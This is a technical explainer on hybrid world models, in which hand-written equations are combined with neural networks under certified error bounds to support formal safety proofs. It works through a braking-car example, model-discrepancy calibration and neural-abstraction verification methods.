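# Hybrid world models: learned components inside formal models with certified error bounds

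## Formal models with learned parts and stated error bounds

A hybrid world model is a mathematical description of part of the world that combines hand-written equations with a neural network fitted to data and states a limit on their combined error. Engineers call this arrangement a grey-box model. Interest in it has grown among researchers who want to prove, rather than only test, that an automated system is safe. Such a proof needs a description of the system's surroundings, and it is hard to write one that is simple enough for people to check and accurate enough for the proof to be useful. The hybrid design keeps the readable equations, uses a network to correct them, and treats the remaining error as a disturbance under which the proof must still hold.

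### World model, specification and verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) gave this line of research its current vocabulary. It divides a safety guarantee into three components. The world model describes mathematically how a system's actions change its surroundings. The safety specification states, also mathematically, which of those changes are acceptable. The verifier is a program that produces the guarantee, ideally as a proof that others can check. If a full proof isn't feasible, the guarantee can be an upper bound on the probability of a violation, or an estimate that converges on the right answer as computing time grows.

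(Machine-learning researchers also use "world model" for the picture of its surroundings that an AI system holds internally, which is the sense in Zou (2026), in *What Today's “World Models” Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*. In a safety proof the world model stands outside the system, and the people who certify the system are the ones who use it.)

Without a world model, a verifier can only prove how a system's outputs relate to its inputs. For a car, it could show that the software commands full braking whenever the sensors report an obstacle. Whether the car then stops in time depends on the tyres, brakes and road, which are not part of the software.

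Testing is the obvious alternative. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a self-driving car that covers a million miles without a test driver intervening. This is evidence of a failure rate below about one per million miles, but only while conditions stay the same, and human drivers may drive more aggressively around such cars once they get used to them. People who build a formal model at least have to write such conditions down.

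A proof holds only relative to the model. If a car's real brakes are weaker than the brakes in the equations, the car can hit an obstacle even though the proof is correct. Song, Xue and colleagues (2025) make the same point in *Singapore Consensus*, a statement of research priorities from an international conference on AI safety, where they write that formal verification gives a 100% guarantee "given specified assumptions". Dalrymple and colleagues offer a simple way to bound the effect of model error. If the model is wrong with probability at most p in each time step, we can be at least (1−p)ⁿ confident that a policy proved safe for n steps will be safe in the real world. With p at one in a thousand, that is about 96% over forty steps and about 37% over a thousand.

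### Why people want to read the model, and why that may limit it

A formal proof is easier to trust than the model it relies on. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that a few hundred lines of human-written code can check a proof, so nobody needs to understand the proof or the AI system that found it. People have to check whether the model's equations match the world, because no comparable program can. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the founding document of a research programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, therefore requires teams of humans to audit the mathematical models, which serve as the "root of trust" for everything certified against them. The modelling language has to be one that people can understand and provers can work with.

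*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) makes a well-known objection to building on human descriptions of the world. Sutton concluded from seventy years of AI research that general methods that exploit growing computing power eventually beat methods built on human knowledge, as they did in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. He argued that because the outside world is endlessly complex, designers should build in only the methods for finding approximations to it.

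For safety proofs, this means that a formalism small enough to audit will be too small to model city traffic or a hospital ward. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues similarly that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules from which to deduce what a system will do. Dalrymple and colleagues concede part of this, as they doubt that any model of human behaviour could be both interpretable and highly accurate.

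One reply comes from Dalrymple, who quotes Sutton at length and proposes that people fix only a framework for writing models and leave the content open. Differential equations are such a framework, since they provide a way to describe change without specifying what changes. AI assistants would then help experts fill in the framework. This proposal addresses who writes the model, but it does less for the auditor, who still has to read the resulting model, however long it is.

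The other reply is that a model can be safe to rely on without being a good predictor. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (Ammann, 2025) gives the example of a model that only places a temperature somewhere below 50. Such a model can be accurate without being exact, and a safety proof needs accuracy first. The model can be written using nondeterminism, which means listing possible outcomes without assigning them probabilities, so that a proof must cover all of them. For example, a model in which a pedestrian may walk in any direction at up to 3 m/s is easy to read and hard to refute. But the car must then keep clear of every spot the pedestrian could reach, and in a crowded street it may not be able to move at all. Sutton's examples are all about performance, so they do not address whether simple models can be safe to rely on, but they do suggest why simple models are so often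 too loose to be useful. A learned component can reduce this looseness.

### White, black and grey boxes

Mixing equations with data is an older practice than the safety debate. It comes from system identification, which builds models of dynamical systems from measurements. *Maximum a Posteriori Joint State Path and Parameter Estimation* (2017) defines the usual terms. Engineers build a white-box model from first principles and knowledge of the system's internals. For a black-box model, they choose a general structure that can reproduce the relation between inputs and outputs, regardless of what happens inside the system. A grey-box model has some parts derived from first principles and others that represent only an observed cause and effect. *A Bird's Eye View of Nonlinear System Identification* (2019) instead distinguishes the models by their sources of information. Black-box modellers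 have only the measured data, while grey-box modellers have at least one other source.

*Grey-box state-space identification of nonlinear mechanical vibrations* (2018) illustrates how grey-box models help an auditor. The nonlinear coefficients in its grey-box models have physical meaning, whereas the comparable black-box models have considerably more coefficients, with no direct interpretation. An engineer can measure a spring's stiffness on a test bench and compare it with the grey-box coefficient, but there is no such test for a single weight in the middle of a neural network.

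The hybrid models that matter for safety proofs are grey boxes that keep the readable part separate from the opaque part. *Embedding Physics Priors in Robot Learning* (2026), a survey, describes architectures in which learned modules interact with physics-based models that remain unchanged. Its examples include a small neural network that corrects a standard vehicle model for autonomous racing and another that learns what a physical model of a shock absorber leaves out. Because the parts are separate, an auditor can still read the physical model. The network remains opaque, so its reliability has to be established another way.

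### The basic equation

That something is an error bound. In its basic form a hybrid model reads

dx/dt = f(x,u) + g(x,u) + d,  with |d| ≤ ε(x).

The state x lists the quantities that describe the system at a moment, such as a car's position and speed, and u is the control input, such as the brake command. The left-hand side is the rate at which the state changes. The function f is the formal core, the explicit part that people can read and provers can handle, and g is the learned component. The term d is the error that remains after both, and ε(x) is the half-width of the error envelope, the set that is supposed to contain d. The envelope's width may vary with the state. The envelope applies within an operating domain, a region of states and conditions that the modeller has to name. If the state has several components, each has its own d and ε.

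Since d stands for whatever f and g miss, some d will always make the equation true, so only the inequality could turn out to be false.

If the inequality holds, the model is sound, meaning that it allows every behaviour the real system can show. The reasoning is short. At each moment the real system has some actual error d. By assumption that d lies inside the envelope, so the system's actual path is one of the paths that the model allows. A proof that covers all allowed paths has therefore covered the actual one. (Dalrymple and colleagues give a general version for models that simplify the state as well: letting the real system take a step and then simplifying must yield nothing that simplifying first and then stepping the model would exclude.)

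The argument doesn't require the network to be accurate or its outputs to be explainable. A badly trained network needs a wide envelope, which may make the proof fail. But it cannot make a false claim provable as long as the envelope covers the network's actual errors. The argument's weak point is that the envelope may be too narrow to cover them.

Researchers already use this equation to design controllers. *Neural Barriers* (2026) combines known nominal dynamics with a neural network that estimates the remaining dynamics, and designs the controller to stay safe under the worst error within the envelope. It assumes that the network's prediction error stays below a number D with probability at least 1−α. Its safety guarantees depend on this bound and hold with at least the same probability.

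### A car that must stop within 40 m

For example, a car travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) on a level road must stop within 40 m. This example ignores reaction time, so braking begins at once. The formal core is the ordinary equations of motion with a nominal braking of 6 m/s². A car that slows at a steady rate b from speed v needs a distance of v²/(2b) to stop, which is 33.3 m at 6 m/s². Under this model, the car stops 6.7 m before the limit.

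Real brakes do not always deliver 6 m/s², because pads wear, discs heat up and roads get wet. Suppose the engineers can guarantee the core's braking figure only to within ±2 m/s². The proof must then cover braking as weak as 4 m/s², which gives a worst-case stopping distance of 400/8 = 50 m. That is too long, so the proof fails. Most stops would be short enough, but the model contains nothing that distinguishes good stops from bad ones, so the proof has to assume the weakest braking every time.

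The engineers now add a network that reads brake temperature, tyre wear and similar measurements. In this situation it outputs a correction of −0.2 m/s², which lowers the predicted braking to 5.8 m/s². If the engineers can guarantee that this corrected figure is accurate to within ±0.5 m/s², the weakest braking the proof must allow for is 5.3 m/s². The worst-case stopping distance is then 400/10.6 = 37.7 m, and the proof succeeds. The braking can vary during the stop as long as it never drops below 5.3 m/s², because the square of the speed after s metres is then at most 400 − 10.6s, which reaches zero at 37.7 m.

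The correction lowered the predicted braking from 6 to 5.8 m/s², which is slightly worse for the car, so all of the benefit came from the narrower envelope. The ±2 envelope had to cover both cold and hot brakes, and both new and worn tyres. A network that can tell these cases apart leaves less variation for the envelope to cover. Stopping within 40 m takes braking of at least 5 m/s², so with a prediction of 5.8 the proof holds for any envelope up to ±0.8.

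The example also shows the two ways an envelope can go wrong. If the brakes deliver only 4.5 m/s², the error is −1.3, well outside the stated ±0.5, and the car needs 44.4 m to stop. The proof contains no mistake, but it no longer applies. If the engineers instead cautiously put ±6 around the core, the envelope is almost certainly true, but it allows for brakes that do nothing. The guarantee is then vacuous, meaning that it is true but too weak to rule out any harmful outcome.

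### Six levels of world model

Dalrymple and colleagues rank approaches to world modelling from 0 to 5 by how much safety each would give if it worked. The right-hand column applies each level to the braking car.

| Level | World model | For the braking car |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions about the world stay implicit in the training data and the implementation | A controller trained on recorded driving |
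| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | A network that predicts the next second of driving |
| 2 | A machine-learned generator of probabilistic causal models, which people test by checking that it gives enough credence to human-made models | A generator that must give due weight to the textbook account of braking |
| 3 | One or more probabilistic causal models, perhaps machine-generated, that human experts have fully audited | Braking equations with probabilities for tyre grip, which engineers have reviewed line by line |
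| 4 | Models formally verified as sound abstractions of fundamental physical laws | A braking model with a proof that it omits nothing physics allows |
| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world | A rule about the software alone, such as never commanding throttle and brake together |

Dalrymple's *Safeguarded AI* describes a programme that aims for levels 2 to 4. The parts of a hybrid model fall at different levels of the scale. Its core could be at level 3 or 4, while the network alone is at level 1.

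The paper allows the levels to be mixed within a single system, for instance with stronger models for the engineered parts and weaker ones for dealings with people. In its example of a self-driving car, experts are expected to encode some components of the world model and data to supply others. The hybrid equation takes the mixing further by putting a network and a physical law in the same sum. The envelope then matters more than the label on either part, because an audited core adds little assurance if the proof also depends on a guessed ε.

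### Where the envelope comes from, and two views of what it achieves

The three kinds of error envelope differ in how they are justified. A proved bound is calculated over every input in a region, which is possible only when the network approximates a known equation or program. A smoothness-based bound combines measurements of the real system with an assumed limit on how fast the unknown part can vary between them. A statistical bound is based on test cases that were not used in training, and holds with a stated probability if future cases resemble them. Only the proved bound requires no assumption about unmeasured behaviour, but it does not cover differences between the equation or program and the real system.

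Supporters and critics of guaranteed safety interpret this situation differently. Supporters think the design extends what formal models can describe. Ammann argues that a conservative but sound model is enough for substantive guarantees, and cites a Google DeepMind table-tennis robot that learned entirely in simulation. The contact between the soft rubber and the ball was the hardest part to model, but adding three springs fitted to data made the simulation good enough for the robot to beat most human players. The example illustrates how much a modest learned correction can extend a physical model, but it is weaker evidence for certified safety because, as Ammann notes, the abstraction has no certified error bound.

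Critics answer that the design moves trust, since people who once had to believe that the system was safe now have to believe that the world model matches the world. Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, says of the whole approach that "you've just moved it around a bit." In a comment under Ammann's reply, he goes further and says it is "risible" to claim that sound models tight enough to be useful are feasible. *Models are Central to AI Assurance* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes a related position from dependability engineering. A self-driving car acts on a model of its surroundings built by a machine-learned perception system, and on this view nobody can assure that model's accuracy. The same problem affects the hybrid equation, because a network that corrects the braking forecast for a wet road needs input showing that the road is wet.

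Ammann replies that every approach to AI safety rests on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. For the braking car, the assumption is that within the operating domain, braking stays between 5.3 and 6.3 m/s² whenever the network predicts 5.8. One stop outside that range refutes the assumption. To conclude from a thousand stops inside the range that the next will also be inside it, we need to know something about how quickly braking can change from one condition to another, or about how closely the next stop will resemble the earlier ones.

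## Where the learned part sits and how it is fitted

The kind of error envelope engineers can get depends on what the network stands in for. Hybrid models use networks in four places, and the table describes each one for the braking car. The last column gives the reference against which engineers measure the network's error.

| Placement | Input | Output | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate for a costly submodel | Whatever the submodel takes, such as speed and brake pressure | What the submodel would return, such as disc temperature | The submodel's equations or code |
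| Additive residual | State, command and extra measurements, such as tyre wear | A correction to the core's prediction, such as −0.2 m/s² | The real car's braking minus the core's prediction |
| Learned coefficient or closure term | State and measurements of conditions | A number or term inside one of the core's equations, such as tyre friction | The real friction |
| Map from sensor data to model state | Camera images, radar returns | A state the core can use, such as the distance to an obstacle | The true state when the sensors took their readings |

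Suppose a detailed simulation of how a brake disc heats up takes an hour to calculate one stop. A surrogate trained on its results can return nearly the same temperature in a millisecond. *A review and perspective on hybrid modeling methodologies* (Schweidtmann, Zhang and von Stosch, 2024) lists this gain in speed among the main reasons for building hybrid models. Engineers can run the simulation on any input and get a result without measurement noise. If its equations are simple enough, they can also prove a limit on how far the surrogate deviates from the simulation for every input in a region. If the simulation ignores the rain that cools the disc, the surrogate will too, and the proof will still be correct because it only covers the difference between the surrogate and the simulation.

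The additive residual, g in the basic equation, lowered the predicted braking from 6 to 5.8 m/s². Its reference is the gap between the real car and the core. Engineers have no equation for that gap; if they did, they would add it to the core. They can only measure it one stop at a time, under the conditions they happen to test.

A learned coefficient sits inside an equation. When the tyres are at the limit of their grip on a level road, a car slows at about 9.8 m/s² times the friction coefficient. A network that puts the coefficient at 0.59 therefore predicts braking of 5.8 m/s², and an error of 0.05 in the coefficient becomes an error of about 0.5 m/s² in the braking. Ordinary cars have no instrument that reads friction, so engineers work it out from the measured braking, and any mistake in the equation ends up in the coefficient. For example, if some test stops took place on a 2% downhill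 slope that nobody recorded, the slope took away about 0.2 m/s² of braking, and the network learns a friction coefficient that is 0.02 too low for those stops. (A closure term does the same job for a whole term of an equation. In weather models it stands for clouds and turbulence too small for the model's grid.)

A sensor map introduces its error before the core calculates anything. The car in the example needs up to 37.7 m to stop. If the map gives a distance of 40 m for an obstacle that is really 37 m away, the car can hit it even though the braking envelope holds. Writing down this map's reference would require a formula that covers every image a road can produce in any weather. Engineers instead have a collection of images with measured distances.

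So only the surrogate has a reference that people can write down, and therefore only it can have a proved bound. The other three need a smoothness-based or a statistical bound. However, if engineers train a residual to correct a coarse simulator towards a more detailed one, it counts as a surrogate for error bounds, because its reference is a program.

### Origins in process engineering

Schweidtmann and colleagues trace current hybrid modelling to a 1992 paper by Psichogios and Ungar, which appeared alongside similar work by several other groups, all modelling chemical and biological reactors. Much of a reactor model consists of balances, equations in which the amount of a substance in the tank changes by what flows in, what flows out and what the reaction makes or consumes. Conservation of mass makes the balances reliable, but the reaction rates are far less certain because they depend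 in complicated ways on many other variables. Psichogios and Ungar kept the mechanistic equations and used a neural network for the unknown quantities inside them, an example of what is called a learned coefficient above.

According to Schweidtmann and colleagues, the 1992 paper showed that built-in knowledge can improve predictions outside the tested conditions, reduce the need for data and make the model easier to interpret. Needing less data matters in this field because a single 250 ml run of a mammalian cell culture costs several hundred dollars, and the amount of data a pure black-box model needs grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

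The review illustrates the saving with a system that has three inputs, x₁, x₂ and x₃. If the response consists only of the inputs' separate effects and their interactions, a black-box modeller needs 2³ = 8 experiments to untangle them. Now suppose theory says that x₃ acts through the factor x₃/(x₃+p), where p is a constant. The model becomes

y = x₃/(x₃+p) · f(x₁,x₂),

where f is here the network. It has only two inputs left, so four experiments are enough. The model also predicts reliably for values of x₃ that nobody has tried, for as long as the mechanism behind the factor continues to govern the system.

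This ability to extrapolate depends on the placement. An additive residual usually improves predictions only within the range of its training data, because nothing constrains the network outside that range. Schweidtmann and colleagues note that the model can still extrapolate if the core does the extrapolating and the network's inputs stay within their training range. A braking network that takes only disc temperature and tyre wear as inputs might meet this condition on a stop from an untested speed, if the speed affects the braking in no other way. They also warn that an error in the built-in knowledge biases the whole model. For example, more training data will not correct a wrong factor for x₃.

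*Modeling chemical processes using prior knowledge and neural networks*, another early work, combined a simple process model with a network that additively corrected the model's errors. It applied this hybrid to penicillin fermentation, where data were sparse and noisy. In regions without data, the simple model determined the predictions. De Veaux, Bain and Ungar (1999) found in *Hybrid neural network models for environmental process control (The 1998 Hunter Lecture)* that first-principles equations made a network's forecasts of an environmental process substantially more stable.

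Process engineers came to call such models hybrid, while control engineers called them grey-box. Grey-box is a somewhat wider term because it also covers first-principles models that engineers complete with empirical formulas rather than machine learning.

### Fitting the core and the network

The simplest way to fit a hybrid model is to choose the core's parameters first, so that the core alone matches the data as well as it can, and then train the network on the remaining errors. *Uncertainty quantification in mechanics* (2026) recommends adding a correction only when these errors show a smooth or correlated pattern. A network cannot learn from pure scatter, but if the core consistently overpredicts braking at high disc temperatures, for example, it is missing something that a network could learn.

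The drawback of fitting the core first is that its parameters have to compensate for whatever the core lacks. Joint fitting avoids this by adjusting the core and the correction at once. *A Framework for the Bayesian Calibration of Complex and Data-Scarce Models* (2026) describes a version that searches simultaneously for the best probability distributions of the parameters and the correction that best explains the data. But a flexible correction can then account for effects that the core should explain.

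*Learning Hybrid Dynamics Models with Simulator-Informed Latent States* (Ensinger, Ziesche and Trimpe, 2024) limits this takeover through the training loss, which adds up the misfit to the measurements, the misfit to a physics-based simulator's output, and λ times the squared size of the learned residual. A larger λ leaves more of the prediction to the simulator. The designer can also force the residual to fade over time, so that the network's accumulated errors die away in a long forecast. The design is harder to audit because the simulator is a black box and the internal states extracted from its output have no direct physical interpretation.

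### Penalties and built-in constraints

Physical knowledge can also enter through the training of the network itself. A physics-informed neural network is one whose loss contains a penalty for breaking a known equation:

loss = (average squared misfit to data) + λ · (average squared violation of the equation).

For the car, the network might give speed as a function of time. Under the equation, speed falls at the braking rate. The software differentiates the network's output at chosen times, compares the slope with the braking rate and adds the squared differences to the loss. This helps when data are scarce, because the equation supplies information at times without measurements.

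The penalty alone guarantees nothing. Training minimises a sum, so the fitted network may violate the equation in order to match the data more closely. The penalty is also an average, which can be small even when one violation is large. If the average squared violation over 1,000 chosen times is 0.01, the slope may be wrong by 0.1 m/s² at every one of those times, or by 3.2 m/s² at one time and by nothing at the other 999. Even a penalty of zero covers only the chosen times, while a safety proof must also cover the times between them. Researchers can derive error bounds for such networks, but this requires a separate calculation over the whole region after training.

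A constraint built into the network's structure, however, holds for every input, including inputs unlike any in the training data. If the last step of the friction network maps every number into the range from 0 to 1, the hybrid model can never predict braking above 9.8 m/s². The penicillin model's predictions likewise had to satisfy its mass-balance equations.

Such a constraint guarantees that the network's output satisfies it, but the output can still be wrong. A network that gives a friction coefficient of 0.9 for an icy road stays within the range from 0 to 1, and the car will still slide past 40 m. The constraint must also be true of the real system. Some racing tyres have friction coefficients above 1, so the built-in limit would cause errors for a car with those tyres.

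### Many ways to explain the same data

Statisticians call the gap between a model and reality model discrepancy, and they have studied what happens when someone fits it together with physical parameters. The usual starting point is the 2001 framework of Kennedy and O'Hagan, in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models*. In its simplest form it reads

measurement = f(x,θ) + δ(x) + noise,

where f is the computer model, θ its unknown parameters and δ the discrepancy. Kennedy and O'Hagan described δ with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over smooth functions. It has the same role as the neural network in a hybrid model.

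In this equation, δ can make up for any choice of θ, because setting δ(x) to the real output minus f(x,θ) matches the real output exactly. Unlimited data would reveal the sum of f and δ within the range of the data, but not how to divide it between them, so θ is not statistically identifiable.

Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan (2014) worked through the consequences with an imaginary "simple machine" that turns effort x into work y. Ideally y = βx, and β, the machine's efficiency, is 0.65. But the machine loses some work to friction, so its real output is

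y = 0.65x/(1 + 0.05x).

At an effort of 4, it delivers 2.17 units of work instead of the ideal 2.6. The experimenter doesn't know about the friction and wants to find β from noisy measurements. O'Hagan (2015), in *Inverting an Imperfect Model*, lists the estimates from fitting the straight line without a discrepancy term. The standard deviations are in brackets.

| Number of measurements | Efforts from 0.1 to 2 | Efforts from 0.1 to 4 | Efforts from 2 to 6 |
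|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.549 (0.063) | 0.562 (0.029) | 0.533 (0.023) |
| 31 | 0.656 (0.038) | 0.570 (0.017) | 0.529 (0.011) |
| 91 | 0.611 (0.021) | 0.571 (0.012) | 0.528 (0.007) |
| Unlimited | 0.605 (0) | 0.565 (0) | 0.529 (0) |

One estimate, 0.656, is close to the true value only by luck, since unlimited data over the same range would give 0.605. In the middle column, the true value is about three standard deviations from the estimate with 11 measurements and more than six with 91, so the extra data made the experimenter more certain of a wrong answer.

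The error grows when the line is extrapolated. With β at 0.565, the line predicts 11.3 units of work at an effort of 20, but the machine delivers 6.5. The correct β would give an even worse prediction of 13, because the line still leaves out friction. A second example from O'Hagan's talk is an object that heats up and then cools. He fitted a simplified formula to 91 temperatures from the early part of the heating. The fitted formula predicted a peak of 19.4 at time 5.0, but the real peak was 12.2 at time 2.2.

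Adding a Gaussian-process discrepancy to the simple machine fixes only some of this. Predictions within the range of the data become accurate and improve with more data. The estimate of β becomes much less overconfident, but it still misses 0.65. Beyond the data, the discrepancy term adds no information, so the prediction falls back on the fitted line. With measurements up to an effort of 4, O'Hagan found the prediction at 6 still acceptable, but it gets worse further out. The prediction intervals there are wide, but he warns that they may not be wide enough. An error envelope extended beyond its operating domain carries the same risk.

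Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan recovered the true β only after adding realistic information about the discrepancy. They required the discrepancy to be zero and flat at zero effort, and to be falling at efforts of 0.5 and 1.5. These constraints amount to knowing, independently of the measurements, that friction takes away more work as the machine works harder.

Li and Xiong (2022), in *Physical Parameter Calibration*, show why some outside information is needed. They split the discrepancy into a part that remains when the parameter is correct and a part caused by a wrong value. The data cannot determine the average of the first part, because a change in that average can offset any change in the parameter. The parameter becomes identifiable if the modeller fixes this average in advance and a wrong parameter value would shift the average of the whole discrepancy. For a falling ball, where air resistance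 is known to matter, they set the average of the first part to a positive constant. When they have no such knowledge, they set it to zero.

The choice can change β considerably. With perfect measurements of the simple machine at efforts from 0 to 4, setting the average to zero gives a β of 0.575, because friction makes the true average negative. Li and Xiong suggest applying the rule only where the model is known to be close to reality. Applying it only to efforts below 0.5, where there is little friction, gives 0.639. Their successor paper, *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Experiments and Extrapolation* (2026), adds a term for effects that the earlier split ignored, and reports accurate predictions for mirrors in chip-making machines at temperatures far above those in the training data. This is encouraging evidence that calibrated models can extrapolate, but the method still needs the averages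 in advance.

Within the operating domain, the split between core and correction matters little for a safety proof. A core that predicts 6 m/s² with a correction of −0.2 and a core that predicts 7 with a correction of −1.2 both give 5.8, so the same envelope fits both. But an auditor could mistake the 7 m/s² for the brakes' real deceleration. *Bayesian Model Calibration for Extrapolative Prediction via Gibbs Posteriors* (2019) warns against expecting physical meaning from parameters fitted in this way. This weakens one of the main attractions of grey-box models, which is that people can compare their coefficients with the physical world. Engineers can preserve this advantage by measuring the parameters separately, for instance on a brake test bench, and holding them fixed while the network trains.

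### What the envelope surrounds

The division between core and network matters more when the envelope surrounds only the core. Aswani, Gonzalez and colleagues (2013) proposed this arrangement in *Provably Safe and Robust Learning-Based Model Predictive Control*. In model predictive control, a controller uses a model to plan a short sequence of commands, carries out the first one and then plans again. Their controller has two models, a simple one with a stated error bound and a learned one that changes as data come in. It uses the learned model to find the plan with the best predicted performance, and the simple model to check that this plan stays within the safety limits under every error the bound allows. A badly trained network can therefore make the plan perform poorly but not make it unsafe, as long as the simple model's error bound holds.

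However, nothing the network learns strengthens the safety proof. With the core's envelope of ±2 m/s², the braking car's worst-case stopping distance stays at 50 m even after a million recorded stops. To be sure of stopping within 40 m, the car would have to drive at no more than 17.9 m/s. Within that limit, the network could still help choose braking that is smoother or wears the pads less.

If the envelope surrounds both the core and the network, as in the *Neural Barriers* controller, learning can strengthen the proof, which is how the car's worst case fell to 37.7 m. But safety then depends on the network's error, so a mistake that would only have worn the brake pads unnecessarily in the other design can cause a crash.

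The correction gives this benefit only if its guaranteed error bound is narrow enough, however accurate the network is on average. Suppose the network is usually right to within 0.1 m/s², but the engineers can guarantee only ±2 m/s² because of a few rare conditions. The weakest braking in the proof is then 3.8 m/s², and the stopping distance is 52.6 m, compared with 50 m for the core alone. The corrected model matches the core at ±1.8 m/s² and gives a shorter distance only with a narrower bound.

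Engineers can also use both envelopes at once. Suppose the network predicts 4.2 ± 0.5 m/s² for hot, worn brakes, a range of 3.7 to 4.7, and the core's envelope excludes anything below 4. If both envelopes are correct, the deceleration must lie between 4 and 4.7 m/s², and the proof can use that range.

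## Proving a network close to known equations

Engineers may want a surrogate for an equation they know exactly, because the equation takes too long to solve or contains terms, such as sines and square roots, that proof software handles badly. Because they know the equation, they can prove a bound on the surrogate's error.

Some surrogates imitate the equation itself and return the rate at which the state changes, while others imitate its solution and return the state at each moment. The proof is more direct for surrogates that imitate the equation, because software can compare them with the equation point by point, whereas the exact solution is usually not available for comparison.

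### Neural abstractions

Abate, Edwards and Giacobbe (2023), in *Neural Abstractions*, start from a known equation dx/dt = f(x) and train a network N to return nearly the same rates of change. The network is ε-close to f over a region if

|f(x) − N(x)| ≤ ε for every x in the region.

The model dx/dt = N(x) + d, with |d| ≤ ε, then allows every path that the known equation allows, for the same reason that the basic hybrid model is sound. Abate and colleagues call the network together with its bound a neural abstraction. If the known equation also has a disturbance of size up to δ, the network must stay within ε − δ of f so that the two errors add up to at most ε.

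Replacing a readable equation with a network can help prove something about it because of the kind of function the network computes. Abate and colleagues use ReLU neurons, which output a weighted sum of their inputs (plus a constant) if the result is positive and zero otherwise. As long as the same neurons are active, the whole network is a linear formula, so it divides the region into flat-sided pieces with one such formula in each. Mature software can calculate the reachable set of a model in this form.

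Training also places the pieces where the equation needs them. For a simplified jet engine with two variables, a regular mesh of 128 pieces had a guaranteed error of 0.083. Networks with about 61 pieces had a guaranteed error of 0.058 on average. (The mesh's figure comes from a general formula, so it may be overcautious.)

Two programs produce the bound in a loop. A learner trains the network on sample points from the region, then a solver, dReal, searches the region for any point where N and f differ by more than ε. dReal works on the formulas themselves and can exclude whole ranges of values at once, so if it finds no such point, there is none. If it finds one, this counterexample and some nearby points are added to the training data, and the learner trains the network again.

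The solver usually takes most of the time. For a jet-engine network with only 26 neurons, training took 19 seconds and certification took 194. Abate and colleagues say the solver is one of the two main limits on the size of their models and networks, because its running time can grow exponentially with the number of variables. The loop can also fail. For a model that nests an exponential inside a sine, a network with ten neurons reached an error of 0.5 within 300 seconds in only five of ten runs.

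### Checking one box at a time

Mathiesen, Vertovec and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Neural Approximations of Nonlinear Dynamics*, keep the definition of ε-closeness but avoid the expensive solver. They use the fact that a smooth curve is almost straight over a short enough interval. One of their test cases is a water tank whose level x changes at the rate

f(x) = 1.5 − √x,

because water flows in steadily and flows out faster when the tank is fuller. Their larger network for this tank has to match f to within 0.007 at every level from 0.1 to 10.

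For levels from 3 to 5, for example, the software first replaces f with its tangent at the middle of the interval, the line −0.5 − 0.25(x − 4). It then calculates how far f can be from this line, a gap called the Taylor remainder. On this interval, f is never below the tangent and at most 0.018 above it. Since 0.018 is larger than the tolerance of 0.007, the software cuts the interval in half before checking the network.

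Between 3 and 4, f lies in a strip that starts at its new tangent and ends 0.0051 above it. The remainder is less than a third of what it was, because it grows roughly with the square of the interval's width. To be within 0.007 of everything in this strip, the network's output may be at most 0.0019 below the tangent and at most 0.007 above it.

Both of these limits are straight lines, so a standard network verifier can check whether the network ever crosses them. Mathiesen and colleagues use one called Marabou. If Marabou proves there is no crossing, the interval is certified. If it finds a crossing, the software calculates f and N at that level. If they differ by more than 0.007, the crossing is a real counterexample. If they differ by less, the crossing only shows that the strip was too wide, so the software halves the interval again.

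With several variables, the intervals become boxes. The software checks each output separately and halves a box along the variable that contributes most to the remainder, so the boxes are smaller where the equation bends more sharply. At a level of 0.1, the water tank's curve bends a thousand times more sharply than at 10, so the intervals there must be roughly thirty times narrower. Each box can also have its own ε, so the envelope can vary with the state, like ε(x) in the basic equation.

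The table compares running times for networks with three layers of 64 neurons. Mathiesen and colleagues certified each network over its whole region on an ordinary desktop processor.

| Known equation | Variables | Box-by-box method | dReal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water tank | 1 | 0.56 s | 458.91 s |
| Nonlinear oscillator | 1 | 0.35 s | 234.52 s |
| Jet engine | 2 | 19.27 s | No result within 1 hour |
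| Steam governor | 3 | 69.47 s | No result within 1 hour |
| Low-thrust spacecraft | 7 | 94.51 s | No result within 1 hour |

The spacecraft has five state variables and two control inputs. Halving a seven-dimensional box along every side would produce 128 smaller boxes, so it matters that the software splits only where it has to. Seven variables is fairly large for this field; Abate and colleagues report that the largest model in an annual competition for verifying nonlinear systems had seven. A car's motion fits into a model of that size, but a street with twenty pedestrians, each with a position and a velocity in two directions, has eighty variables, not counting the cars.

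These proofs do not require the known function to be smooth everywhere. One benchmark contains √x in a region that starts at x = 0, where the slope is infinite. The method certified the benchmark's larger network in 2.14 seconds from the formula alone.

### What a low average error is worth

Mathiesen and colleagues also tested a network that predicts a whole path at once. It uses Koopman theory, which represents a nonlinear system by a larger set of numbers that evolve linearly. The network converts the starting state into these numbers, multiplies them by a fixed matrix once for each time step, and converts the results back. It predicts 50 further states from two starting coordinates. The reference was an exact formula for the paths, with a tolerance of 0.1 for every output.

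The network's mean squared error on validation data was 0.002, which corresponds to a typical error of about 0.045, less than half the tolerance. Even so, the verification found 29 counterexamples and certified 99.03% of the region in under three minutes.

All 29 counterexamples came from two starting points near a corner of the region. Each counterexample is a single output that misses the tolerance, and when the network gets a path wrong, it tends to get many states along that path wrong. Mathiesen and colleagues point out that training data often under-represent the corners.

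The validation error could not have ruled this out. Since 0.002 is one fifth of 0.1², a mean squared error of 0.002 is compatible with errors above 0.1 in up to a fifth of the predictions. The true share was evidently much smaller, but the verifier was needed to establish that and to locate the errors. An average also depends on how much of the data falls in each part of the region. For the braking car, test stops are rare in the corner of the region with the hottest brakes and the most worn tyres, where braking is weakest.

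Engineers can still use the result by restricting the operating domain to the certified boxes, provided they can also show that the system never starts from a state outside them. This excludes less than 1% of the region. Some of that may be excluded unnecessarily, because a single point that violates the tolerance leaves its whole box uncertified. dReal would have returned one counterexample and no information about the rest of the region.

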